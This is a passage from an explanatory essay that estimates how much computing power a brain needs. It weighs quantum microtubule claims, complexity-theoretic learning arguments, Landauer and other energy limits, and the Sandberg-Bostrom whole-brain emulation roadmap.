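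Some theories give quantum mechanics a role in the brain without any quantum computing. In *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, Kurita accepts that Tegmark's calculation rules out neural networks as quantum computers, but argues that decoherence alone does not make a system classical. The physicist Henry Stapp answered Tegmark in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Stapp's theory relies on decoherence, and he says that its quantum effects are not the ones that quantum computers use. These theories therefore give no particular reason to expect the computing power needed for a simulation to grow as 2^*n*.

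### Anaesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this by injecting male rats with a drug that stabilises microtubules. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and the researchers timed how long each rat took to stop turning over when placed on its back. *Conscious active inference II*, from the same laboratory, reports that the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer than they had before receiving the drug, a large effect of 1.9 standard deviations. It cites a later study in mice as confirmation.

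The rat experiment is evidence that microtubules influence how isoflurane works, but nobody measured a quantum state, so it is not evidence of quantum computation. Microtubules carry materials along nerve fibres, and a drug that stabilises them could change an animal's response to an anaesthetic through ordinary chemistry, which a classical model of the cell could include.

Another experiment measured how far energy moves through microtubules in solution. When tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, absorbs ultraviolet light, it can pass the energy to other tryptophans nearby. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, a 2026 paper, reports that the energy normally travelled 6.6 nm, but only 5.6 nm with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 nm with isoflurane. This shows that anaesthetics affect a process in microtubules that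 involves quantum physics. But a tubulin unit is about 8 nm long, so even without an anaesthetic the energy did not travel the length of one unit, let alone far enough for a computation across a cell.

*Quantum theories of consciousness*, a 2026 critical review, describes a more demanding test. Researchers would give several anaesthetics at various concentrations and measure the quantum signals in microtubules. If Orch OR is right, higher doses should weaken the signals more, and the drugs that weaken them most should also cause unconsciousness most readily. According to the review, only computer modelling has shown such a correlation so far. Even if the experiment succeeded, it would link the signals to consciousness without showing that they carry out a computation.

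### Light from protein networks

The strongest recent claim about computing power comes from work on superradiance. When *n* molecules share the energy of a single photon, they can emit light together at up to *n* times the rate of one molecule alone. The review *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) calls superradiance a true quantum effect and cites studies of it in the light-harvesting structures of photosynthesis and in microtubules.

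Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures*, looked for superradiance by measuring the fraction of absorbed photons that a protein re-emits. They used purified tubulin and microtubules from pig brains, in a salt solution at room temperature. Under 280 nm light, the fraction was 10.6% for separate tubulin units and 17.6% for microtubules. At 295 nm, where only tryptophan absorbs, it was 10.9% for tubulin and 14.7% for microtubules. Their model of superradiance also predicts an increase when tubulin assembles into microtubules.

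The increase is real but could have another cause. Babcock and colleagues note that tryptophan's yield varies from about a tenth to three times its value in water, depending on the protein. They think it unlikely that assembly raised the yield just by making tryptophan lose less energy as heat, because the yield fell when tryptophan became part of tubulin. This inference is reasonable, but they did not directly observe a shared quantum state. Stray light and impurities prevented them from testing larger structures, such as the bundles of microtubules in nerve fibres.

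The researchers' largest models contain more than 100,000 tryptophans. A general quantum state of that many two-state systems would need 2^100,000 weights, but the model includes only one excitation at a time, which they consider realistic because living tissue produces so little light. The excitation can be on any of *n* molecules, so the state needs only *n* weights. This let them solve the model on a conventional supercomputer, using a table of about *n*² numbers. Classical computers therefore already simulate the best-supported quantum effect in microtubules.

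An earlier calculation, *On the existence of superradiant excitonic states in microtubules* (2018), predicted states of the opposite kind, which emit light so slowly that they could last hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to matter to a neuron. But tryptophan also loses energy as heat. At the rate Babcock and colleagues use for this loss, an excitation that never emitted light would still be gone in about 0.3 nanoseconds.

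*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) uses superradiance to estimate computing power. The brightest shared states last about 10^−13 seconds, so Kurian sets an upper bound of 10^13 operations per second for the bundle of protein fibres in one axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's spikes. He compares this with about 10^3 operations per second for a neuron that computes only by spiking. For 10^11 neurons, the total rises from 10^14 operations per second with spiking alone to an upper bound of 10^24.

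Kurian's bound is a limit on how often something could happen, not a count of computations found in a cell. Showing that the fibres compute would require identifying what sets their inputs, how one state determines the next, and how the result changes a neuron's firing. Kurian calculates that a brain working at the maximum rate would exchange up to about 10^5 watts with its surroundings. A living brain uses about 20 watts, and 10^5 watts of heat would warm it by some 17 degrees every second. Kurian suggests that a somewhat lower rate would be sustainable over a lifetime, but he compares the energy with the brain's entire rest mass, which no living tissue can use as fuel. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025), which he co-wrote, applies the same method to a slime mould and calls its bound "predicted and prospective", because nobody has yet observed superradiance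 in the mould's fibres.

### Why quantum chemistry does not require a quantum computer

Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence for quantum effects in the brain "beyond quantum chemistry". Quantum chemistry determines the shapes of proteins, the strength of chemical bonds and how easily an ion passes through a channel, but a simulation can use these properties without reproducing the quantum effects behind them.

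A program can simulate an ion channel that is either open or closed without simulating its atoms, because it needs only the rates at which the channel opens and closes. Suppose measurements show that a closed channel opens at a rate of 100 times per second and an open one closes at a rate of 400. In each time step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program opens a closed channel with a probability of 0.01 and closes an open one with a probability of 0.04. The simulated channel is then open a fifth of the time, because 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The two rates depend on the quantum mechanics of thousands of atoms, and a quantum effect such as tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, might change them. If researchers had to calculate the rates from first principles, they could do so once for each kind of channel instead of at every step for every channel in the brain.

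Decoherence makes this shortcut safe. If a channel could remain in a superposition of open and closed, the two possibilities might later interfere, and probabilities alone would then give the wrong answer. Once the channel's interactions with its surroundings have suppressed this interference, probabilities are enough, and the program can pick one outcome at random. The shortcut would fail if entanglement between many molecules lasted long enough to affect a neuron's firing, which the experiments on microtubules have not shown.

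A quantum brain would also raise the emulation estimate much more than the task estimate, unless people used the quantum effects to do things that are hard for classical machines. There is little sign that they do. No everyday human ability seems to require a quantum computer, and people are terrible at finding the prime factors of very large numbers, which quantum computers should be good at. The factoring example is only weak evidence, because there was no evolutionary pressure to be good at it.

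### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi and colleagues argue that no practical amount of computing is enough to learn human-like behaviour from data. They accept that human thinking may be computable. Their argument concerns the computing needed for training and does not depend on quantum mechanics.

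Van Rooij and colleagues describe each situation a person might face as a string of *n* bits. A learner may draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour, and must then produce a program of limited length. In a new situation, the program only has to be slightly more likely to produce human-like behaviour than one that picks behaviours at random. They prove that, if a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can do this.

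The proof connects learning to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. Someone supplies examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which is true. Hirahara proved that it is NP-hard, which means that an efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to a huge family of problems whose answers are easy to check, such as timetabling. Most computer scientists think no such solution exists.

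An efficient learner probably cannot exist, because it would let us solve Hirahara's problem efficiently. We could give the learner the labelled examples as if they were human behaviour, then test the program it produces on new examples. If that program does better than chance, a short program that predicts every label must exist. If it does not, there is no such short program, because the learner would otherwise have succeeded.

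This argument works only if the learner has to succeed with whatever examples Hirahara's problem supplies. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, identifies this as an unjustified assumption about the data. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that no efficient method can learn from every possible collection of examples. Human behaviour is one particular collection, and it may be far easier to learn from.

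Encryption shows how large the difference can be. If the labels come from a good cipher, a short program that contains the key predicts all of them, but they look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour is more predictable than this, since people answer greetings with greetings and reuse the same words, so even crude statistics predict some of what they do. The proof also uses no facts about people. If photographs replaced situations and the names of animals replaced behaviour, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to recognise cats, which machines already do.

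Guerzhoy sees two main barriers to repairing the proof. A repair would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" to show that real human behaviour includes the hard cases. It would also have to account for the built-in bias of particular learning systems towards certain patterns, which may suit human data well. Restricting the proof to a subset of the data would not avoid the difficulty, because someone would have to define the subset.

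Van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems that people can build in the near future "decoys" at best. Imitating people in many situations does not prove that a system thinks as they do, but the theorem rules out doing even slightly better than chance, and language models predict human writing far better than that. The theorem describes how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity does not strictly contradict it. That success does suggest that human writing is nothing like the cipher.

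Children also learn to behave like people. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution had already done most of the necessary computation over hundreds of millions of years, and that engineers don't have the computing power to repeat it. This may be right, but it depends on how much computation evolution did and how much of it engineers can skip. NP-hardness can't be used to estimate either amount, because it describes how the computation needed in the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, not how many FLOP a particular task requires.

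## Upper bounds from energy and information

Unlike complexity theory, physics can set a numerical upper limit on how much computation a brain does. A brain has a known power supply, temperature, mass and size, and each restricts any device that processes information, however it works. The limits from mass and size are extremely high, but the limit from energy is low enough to compare with other estimates.

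### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A simple memory could consist of a single gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle, with the molecule in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the memory, someone has to get the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. They can remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so this takes work, at least *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The energy ends up as heat in the surroundings.

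The same minimum applies to any memory. The entropy of a system is *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in. Erasing a bit reduces two possible states to one, so the memory's entropy falls by *k* ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2, which means they absorb at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Carlsmith found that experts widely accept the principle, and several experiments support it.

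At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is

*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

A brain that runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Cold air around the head does not raise this limit, because the brain releases its heat into blood and bone that are about as warm as it is.

Twenty watts is a generous estimate of the power the brain has for computation, since most estimates of its total power lie between 10 and 20 watts and perhaps 40% of its energy goes to maintenance. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 watts it assigns to spikes in the cortex and gets 1.2 × 10^21. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gets 1.6 × 10^22, but he uses a Landauer limit of 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, less than half the correct value.

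### From erasures to FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls his argument from erasures to computing power the "limit method". An ordinary FLOP takes two *n*-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least *n* bits. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives *n* log *n* bits as a more realistic figure, or about 33 bits for 10-bit numbers. Carlsmith cites higher figures for existing digital designs.

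| Operation | Bits erased | Maximum per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit FLOP, counting only the lost input | 4 | 2 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit FLOP, counting only the lost input | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 10-bit FLOP, with intermediate results | 33 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit multiplication, efficient digital design | 512 | 10^19 |
| 8-bit multiplication, one erasure for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

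These limits are for a computer that does ordinary arithmetic with the same power supply as the brain, and they apply to the brain only if it works in a similar way. Carlsmith extends his comparison with an old bridge by supposing that each brick takes a pound of mortar. If the old bridge is made of brick and used 100,000 pounds of mortar, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If the old bridge is made of steel, we can't work out how many bricks a new one needs from the amount of mortar.

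His argument therefore also requires that the smallest useful operation in a brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. If both are true, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. If reproducing each operation took 1,000 FLOP, the limit would rise to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

Two of the physicists he consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, seemed to expect both claims to hold. In Kaplan's experience with simple operations, a system rarely does much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel pointed out that perception discards a huge amount of information. Trillions of photons from a flying rock reach the eye, and the brain has to work out from them whether to dodge left or right.

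### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for reversible computing, which erases no information. A computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only 81 has lost information, because many pairs of numbers add up to 81. If it also keeps the 58, it can recover the 23, so it has erased nothing. Intermediate results would soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state. As Carlsmith understands it, the extra time and memory needed are fairly modest, but some researchers dispute whether repeatedly reading inputs and writing outputs would still erase bits.

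The number of erasures is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Finding the two prime factors of a large number doesn't have to erase any information, since multiplying the factors gives the number back, but it can take an enormous number of FLOP. If the brain computed reversibly, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s might not be enough to match it.

The best reply is that the brain's machinery wastes too much energy for this. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts also lose very little heat, which engineers find extremely difficult. The V100, a computer chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, spends about a billion times the Landauer limit on each FLOP. Known processes in the brain are also far above the limit:

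- Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 25 *kT*, or 36 times the Landauer limit.
- *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* puts the cost of one spike at 23 trillionths of a joule, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits. David Wolpert, another physicist Carlsmith consulted, described a spike as very complicated machinery for passing on a single bit.
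- Neurons rely on chemicals that spread by diffusion, and they boost signals to overcome noise. Kaplan noted that both processes increase entropy, so neither can be reversible.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that a brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. Twenty watts can supply the energy for about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so his estimate would lower the limit to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

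Not all of Carlsmith's advisers agreed. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, saw no sign of anything like it in biology, but he thought some nearly reversible processes might still contribute to the brain's computation. Christiano also raised the possibility that brains could have relied on reversible operations from the start if evolution had produced a mechanism for them.

Carlsmith concludes that the brain's performance is very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10^21. But he does not consider the method conclusive. His conclusion is an informed opinion about how brains work, and the laws of thermodynamics alone would not justify it. The arguments he finds most persuasive concern how much heat the brain's machinery gives off, and they would work just as well without Landauer's principle. His confidence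 also depends on the experts' judgement and on the lower figures from his other methods.

### Merkle's estimate from nerve impulses

A limit based on the energy a nerve signal uses is much lower. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) calculates the energy a spike needs to travel along an axon. Many axons have a fatty coating called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. At each jump, the membrane loses its electric charge and the cell has to restore it.

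A gap of 30 square micrometres can store charge with a capacitance of 3 × 10^−13 farads, and the coated stretch next to it adds about twice as much. The voltage involved is about 0.11 volts, so the energy per jump is

½*CV*² = ½ × 9 × 10^−13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^−15 joules

The energy used per jump is nearly two million times the Landauer limit. Merkle assumed that 10 of the brain's 25 watts are available for computing, which allows at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

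To convert jumps into synapse operations, he reasoned that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. In that time a signal travels roughly 100 millimetres and can cross at most 100 synapses, which take about a millisecond each. That gives one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump. The conversion is weak because it follows a single path, while an axon branches and one spike can reach thousands of synapses.

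But a separate calculation supports the result. Sandberg reports an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that each transmission across a synapse uses about 10^−14 joules. Even if the brain used all of its 20 watts for this, it could make only 2 × 10^15 transmissions per second.

Merkle compared his limit with two other estimates, one from counting synapses and one from the retina, and settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. His method puts an upper bound on the number of signals, but a computer might need many FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one. At 100 FLOP per signal, 2 × 10^15 signals per second would take 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Merkle's limit applies only to brains made of neurons, whereas Landauer's would apply to any irreversible computer at the same temperature and power.

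### How efficient is the brain?

Sandberg compared the brain with the Landauer limit in two ways and got very different results. In the first, he divided the erasures the limit permits among the brain's synapses, which gave each synapse 20 million per second. A computer needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s to simulate one small piece of a neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard description of how ion channels produce a spike. Comparing these two figures puts a synapse within a factor of 17 of the limit, or about 7 if the value he used for the limit is corrected.

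This comparison measures the simulation's work, not the synapse's. A simpler neuron model needs 13 FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,200, so using it would make the same synapse seem almost 100 times less efficient.

His second comparison uses the rate at which a network of neurons loses information about its earlier states. In one simple model, the network loses about one bit per neuron per spike. For 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second, erasing information at that rate would take at least 3 × 10^−10 watts, so the brain uses nearly 11 orders of magnitude more power than this minimum. Sandberg regards the minimum as a very weak lower limit on the brain's energy needs.

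*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) claims that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum for computing and communication. It assumes that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and that each erases 128 bits. This would take at least 2.37 watts, which the paper compares with the roughly 3 watts the brain actually uses for these tasks. The result depends on the assumed number of operations; at 10^15 per second, the minimum would be 0.0004 watts. The review *Information thermodynamics* (2024) finds that neural activity uses much more energy than the Landauer limit.

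Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues more carefully that the brain is close to the practical limits for a machine that has to compute reliably and move information. Moving a bit along a wire takes energy, and an ordinary computer has to fetch each stored connection strength from memory before using it. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, so only the spikes have to travel. If Cannell is right, computers that match the brain's energy efficiency will have little room to improve further, but if the brain is a million times less efficient than it could be, they could keep improving long afterward.

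Critics have questioned Cannell's minimum energy for sending a bit along a wire. He models a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to spend energy to pass on a bit. He points out that this model correctly predicts the capacitance of ordinary wires, about 1.3 × 10^−10 farads per metre. Charging a metre of such wire to one volt takes about 6.5 × 10^−11 joules. But one critic noted that a standard network cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. At 3 watts, this is about 3 × 10^−12 joules per bit per metre, some 20 times less. The cable uses less energy because each bit travels along it as a pulse, so the sender does not have to charge the whole cable for every bit. This counts against treating Cannell's figure as a law of physics, though it does not show that brain tissue could send bits the same way.

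Other critics accept that the brain may use energy efficiently but doubt that this matters much for AI. Birds fly very efficiently, but aircraft burn cheap fuel and fly faster. A machine that used a kilowatt, 50 times as much power as a brain, would use about $900 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Cannell's view does not imply that the brain performs anywhere near 7 × 10^21 operations per second. He thinks a single graphics chip performs about as many FLOP/s as a brain. A machine can be close to the practical limit but far from Landauer's limit if reliable signalling takes much more energy than erasing a bit.

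In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that thinking computers are a long way off. He claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts, a trillion times as much as a brain, and that closing this gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg replied that energy efficiency was doubling about every 1.6 years, not every three, which would shorten the time to about 63 years. He also calculated that Krauss's figure corresponds to about 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average efficiency of computers then in use, which is more than most estimates for the brain. A good graphics chip of the time used 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and such chips would need only 40,000 watts to reach that speed.

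Sandberg doubts that machines need as much energy as the brain, because they may solve the same problem differently. For example, people take about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds.

### Limits from mass and size

Two further limits hold even for a reversible computer. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can contain:

*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits

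Here *R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses the region, *E* is the total energy inside, including the energy equivalent of any mass, *c* is the speed of light, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A spherical brain of 1.5 kilograms and 1.5 litres would have a radius of about 7 centimetres, and its mass is equivalent to 1.35 × 10^17 joules, so the bound is about 3 × 10^42 bits.

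The Margolus-Levitin bound limits speed. A quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible level needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *h* = 6.6 × 10^−34 joule-seconds is the Planck constant. It can therefore make at most 4*E*/*h* such changes per second. For the brain's whole mass, this is

4 × 1.35 × 10^17 / (6.6 × 10^−34) ≈ 8 × 10^50 changes per second

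These limits support the claim that a brain is computable. A region with finite information has a finite number of distinguishable states, so in principle a finite table could list, for every current state and input, the probability of each next state to any chosen accuracy. A Turing machine can use any finite table. The speed limit also rules out an accelerating Turing machine, because each doubling of its speed would need twice as much energy.

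The argument shows only that such a table exists, not that anyone could find or store it. The table would need up to 2^(3 × 10^42) rows, so the argument does not rebut the criticism that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a brain.

Neither limit is useful for estimating the computing power needed to simulate a brain. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass were converted to energy, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. A brain cannot use its mass this way. Even with only the 20 joules a brain uses in one second, the Margolus-Levitin bound would be 10^35 changes per second, more than ten trillion times the Landauer figure.

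The Bekenstein bound can at least rule out impossible estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom use it to reject a 2003 claim that human memory can hold 10^8432 bits. That figure is roughly the number of ways to choose 1,000 neurons from 10^11. Recording one such choice takes only about 28,000 bits, the base-two logarithm of that number.

### Why simulating the molecules costs more

None of these limits applies to the computing power needed to simulate a brain in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating every molecule would take 10^43 FLOP/s, assuming 10^25 molecules, 1,000 FLOP per molecule for each update, and 10^15 updates per second. This is about 21 orders of magnitude above the Landauer figure for the brain, but the two numbers do not conflict.

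A sealed flask of water at body temperature erases no bits and uses no power, so an argument from its energy use would give it a computing capacity of zero. But its molecules collide constantly, and a program that followed every collision would need about as many FLOP/s as a molecular simulation of a brain. An ordinary computer uses energy at every step of calculating these collisions, even though the collisions themselves use none.

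If an irreversible computer at body temperature erased just one bit per FLOP, a molecular simulation of a brain would use at least 3 × 10^22 watts, more than 100,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The simulation would need this much power even though the brain itself runs on 20 watts.

The limit method therefore applies to task estimates. It could also put an upper bound on an emulation estimate, but only if the brain has scale separation. Otherwise, a model would have to include the molecular motion.

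## The emulation roadmap: cost by level of detail

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on what the model can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for a series of levels of detail, from a model of groups of neurons down to a model of every molecule. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and people still use its figures. Zanichelli and colleagues quote its range for a human brain, 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, and call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". These figures cover running a finished model in real time, but not the computing needed to turn a scan into a model and set its parameters.

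### The assumptions and scale separation

The roadmap follows Nick Szabo's proposal that anyone who designs a technology nobody can yet build should list its untested assumptions and suggest experiments to test them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume computability, scale separation and a realistic computer that can run the model. They also assume that researchers can understand the brain's parts well enough to simulate them accurately without understanding the whole brain, and that the model does not need the entire body. Reproducing behaviour requires no strong philosophical assumptions, but reproducing conscious experience requires that the same mental state can occur in different materials.

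Scale separation has the most influence on the computing power needed because it determines how much detail the model can omit. In a laser, for example, vast numbers of atoms exchange energy with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but on a larger scale the light consists of a few patterns of vibration, called modes, which grow or fade. The atoms typically settle long before a mode has changed much, so a physicist can predict the modes accurately without following any atoms.

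Turbulent water lacks scale separation because large eddies break up into smaller and smaller ones, with no gap between sizes where a modeller could safely stop. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that predicting the large eddies requires simulating all the small ones. This is slightly too strong, because engineers predict the average drag on a ship by approximating the small eddies and adjusting the approximations to fit experiments. If the brain also lacks scale separation, similar approximations might reproduce its typical activity but lose a particular person's memories.

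A model might replace a synapse's detailed chemistry with a simple rule for how the synapse's strength changes. If that fails, it might still track chemical concentrations instead of individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and track only minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. To find out how much detail a model needs, they suggest simulating the same piece of brain at several levels of detail and comparing the results with the real tissue. If a coarse model reproduces what the tissue computes, that piece of brain has scale separation at or above the coarse model's level. Other parts of the brain might still need more detail.

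The answer also depends on what the emulation is for. The roadmap's least strict standard for a working emulation requires typical brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A stricter standard requires the full range of human behaviour and learning, and a still stricter one requires the memories and skills of one particular person.

### From groups of neurons to single molecules

John Fiala, one of the workshop's participants, proposed the list of levels that the roadmap adapts. Sandberg and Bostrom give FLOP/s figures for eight of the eleven levels:

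| Level | What the model tracks | Number of items | FLOP per item per step | Steps per second | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules (metabolites) | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
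| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Levels 1 and 2 model whole mental functions or brain regions. They would need little computing power, but researchers would have to know what each region computes. Level 11 models quantum interactions, and the roadmap gives no FLOP/s figure for it.

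The roadmap's factors for level 4 do not multiply to its total of 10^18 FLOP/s. Ten FLOP for each of 10^15 connections, 1,000 times a second, is 10^19 FLOP/s. The total would be right for 10^14 connections, which is at the low end of the usual range, or for one FLOP per connection.

Both totals assume that the program updates every connection every millisecond, although most connections carry no spike in any given millisecond. The roadmap also has a formula, taken from a 2007 review by Romain Brette and colleagues, for a simulator that updates neurons at every step but works on a synapse only when a spike arrives:

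operations per second = *c*_U × *N*/*dt* + *c*_P × *F* × *N* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *dt* is the length of a step, *F* is the firing rate and *p* is the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron takes *c*_U FLOP, and delivering a spike to one synapse takes *c*_P. Suppose 10^11 neurons each fire once a second and have 10^4 synapses, and a step lasts 0.1 milliseconds. Each second then requires 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 deliveries. If each update or delivery takes 10 FLOP, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one fiftieth of the roadmap's figure. This saving is possible only if the program can wait until a spike reaches a synapse and then calculate what happened there since the previous spike. Simple synapse models allow this, but realistic ones may not.

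**Level 5.** A neuron at this level is a branching electrical cable. Modellers divide the cable into compartments short enough for the voltage to be nearly the same throughout each one, which may mean 10 micrometres or less where the branches are dense. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^4 compartments in each of 10^11 neurons, or roughly one per synapse. Ion channels can open within 0.1 milliseconds, so the model takes 10^4 steps a second. At 1,000 FLOP per compartment per step, the total is

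10^11 × 10^4 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s

This is probably ten times too high. The figure of 1,000 FLOP comes from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich (2004), who counted the operations needed to simulate a neuron for one millisecond with various models. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 1,200. This covers the whole millisecond, however many steps the program divides it into, so it should be multiplied by 1,000 milliseconds, not 10,000 steps, which gives a total of 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom make the opposite mistake. They treat the 1,200 operations as the number needed for a full second and get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the same equations and number of compartments, about 8,000 times less than their original figure.

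A simpler model might reduce the computation further. Izhikevich's own model needs 13 FLOP per millisecond and reproduces as many kinds of firing pattern as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. If a similar shortcut worked for every compartment, level 5 would need about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. But the quantities in his model do not correspond to particular ion channels, so it could not predict the effect of, for example, a drug that blocks one kind of channel.

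**Level 10**, which follows every molecule, takes 21 orders of magnitude more FLOP/s than the roadmap's figure for level 5. Molecules move and vibrate so fast that the program needs much shorter time steps, which account for 11 of those orders of magnitude. The larger number of items accounts for the other 10. Storing each molecule's type, position, velocity and state would take 3 × 10^26 bytes, at 31 bytes per molecule.

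The same method works for smaller brains, but it is easy to misapply. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a detailed fruit fly brain needs 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. It multiplies the 10^9 spikes that reach the fly's synapses each second by the 1.2 million FLOP/s that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations need. But those equations take the same amount of computation whether or not a neuron fires, so the firing rate should not be a factor. With one compartment per synapse, 100,000 neurons and 1,000 synapses on each, the fly needs about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

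### Which level would be enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom report that an informal poll of the workshop's participants on this question found an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, though most of a later, better understood emulation could run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing the differences between individual brains takes at least level 4, and that fully capturing the contribution of ion channels and chemical signals inside cells probably takes level 6 or deeper.

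Even the consensus ranges from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million. It is also weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe. Carboncopies, a group working on an updated roadmap, names 13 participants, who had come to discuss how to emulate a brain. The physicist Richard Jones disagrees with them. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide, he argues that an emulation would have to simulate molecules and is therefore infeasible. If he means that it must follow every molecule, the roadmap's estimate of 10^43 FLOP/s supports him. If simulating the concentrations and states of proteins would be enough, the estimate is 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP/s, which is enormous but much less obviously out of reach.

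Sandberg and Bostrom also rated how likely an emulation is to need various features that simple models leave out, and how much trouble each would cause.

| Feature | Will an emulation need it? | Difficulty if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses; undiscovered signalling chemicals and ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Chemicals that spread between cells; the body's chemistry; growth of new cells and connections | Somewhat likely | Medium |
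| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Electrical effects between neighbouring neurons | Possible | Medium |
| The brain's activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

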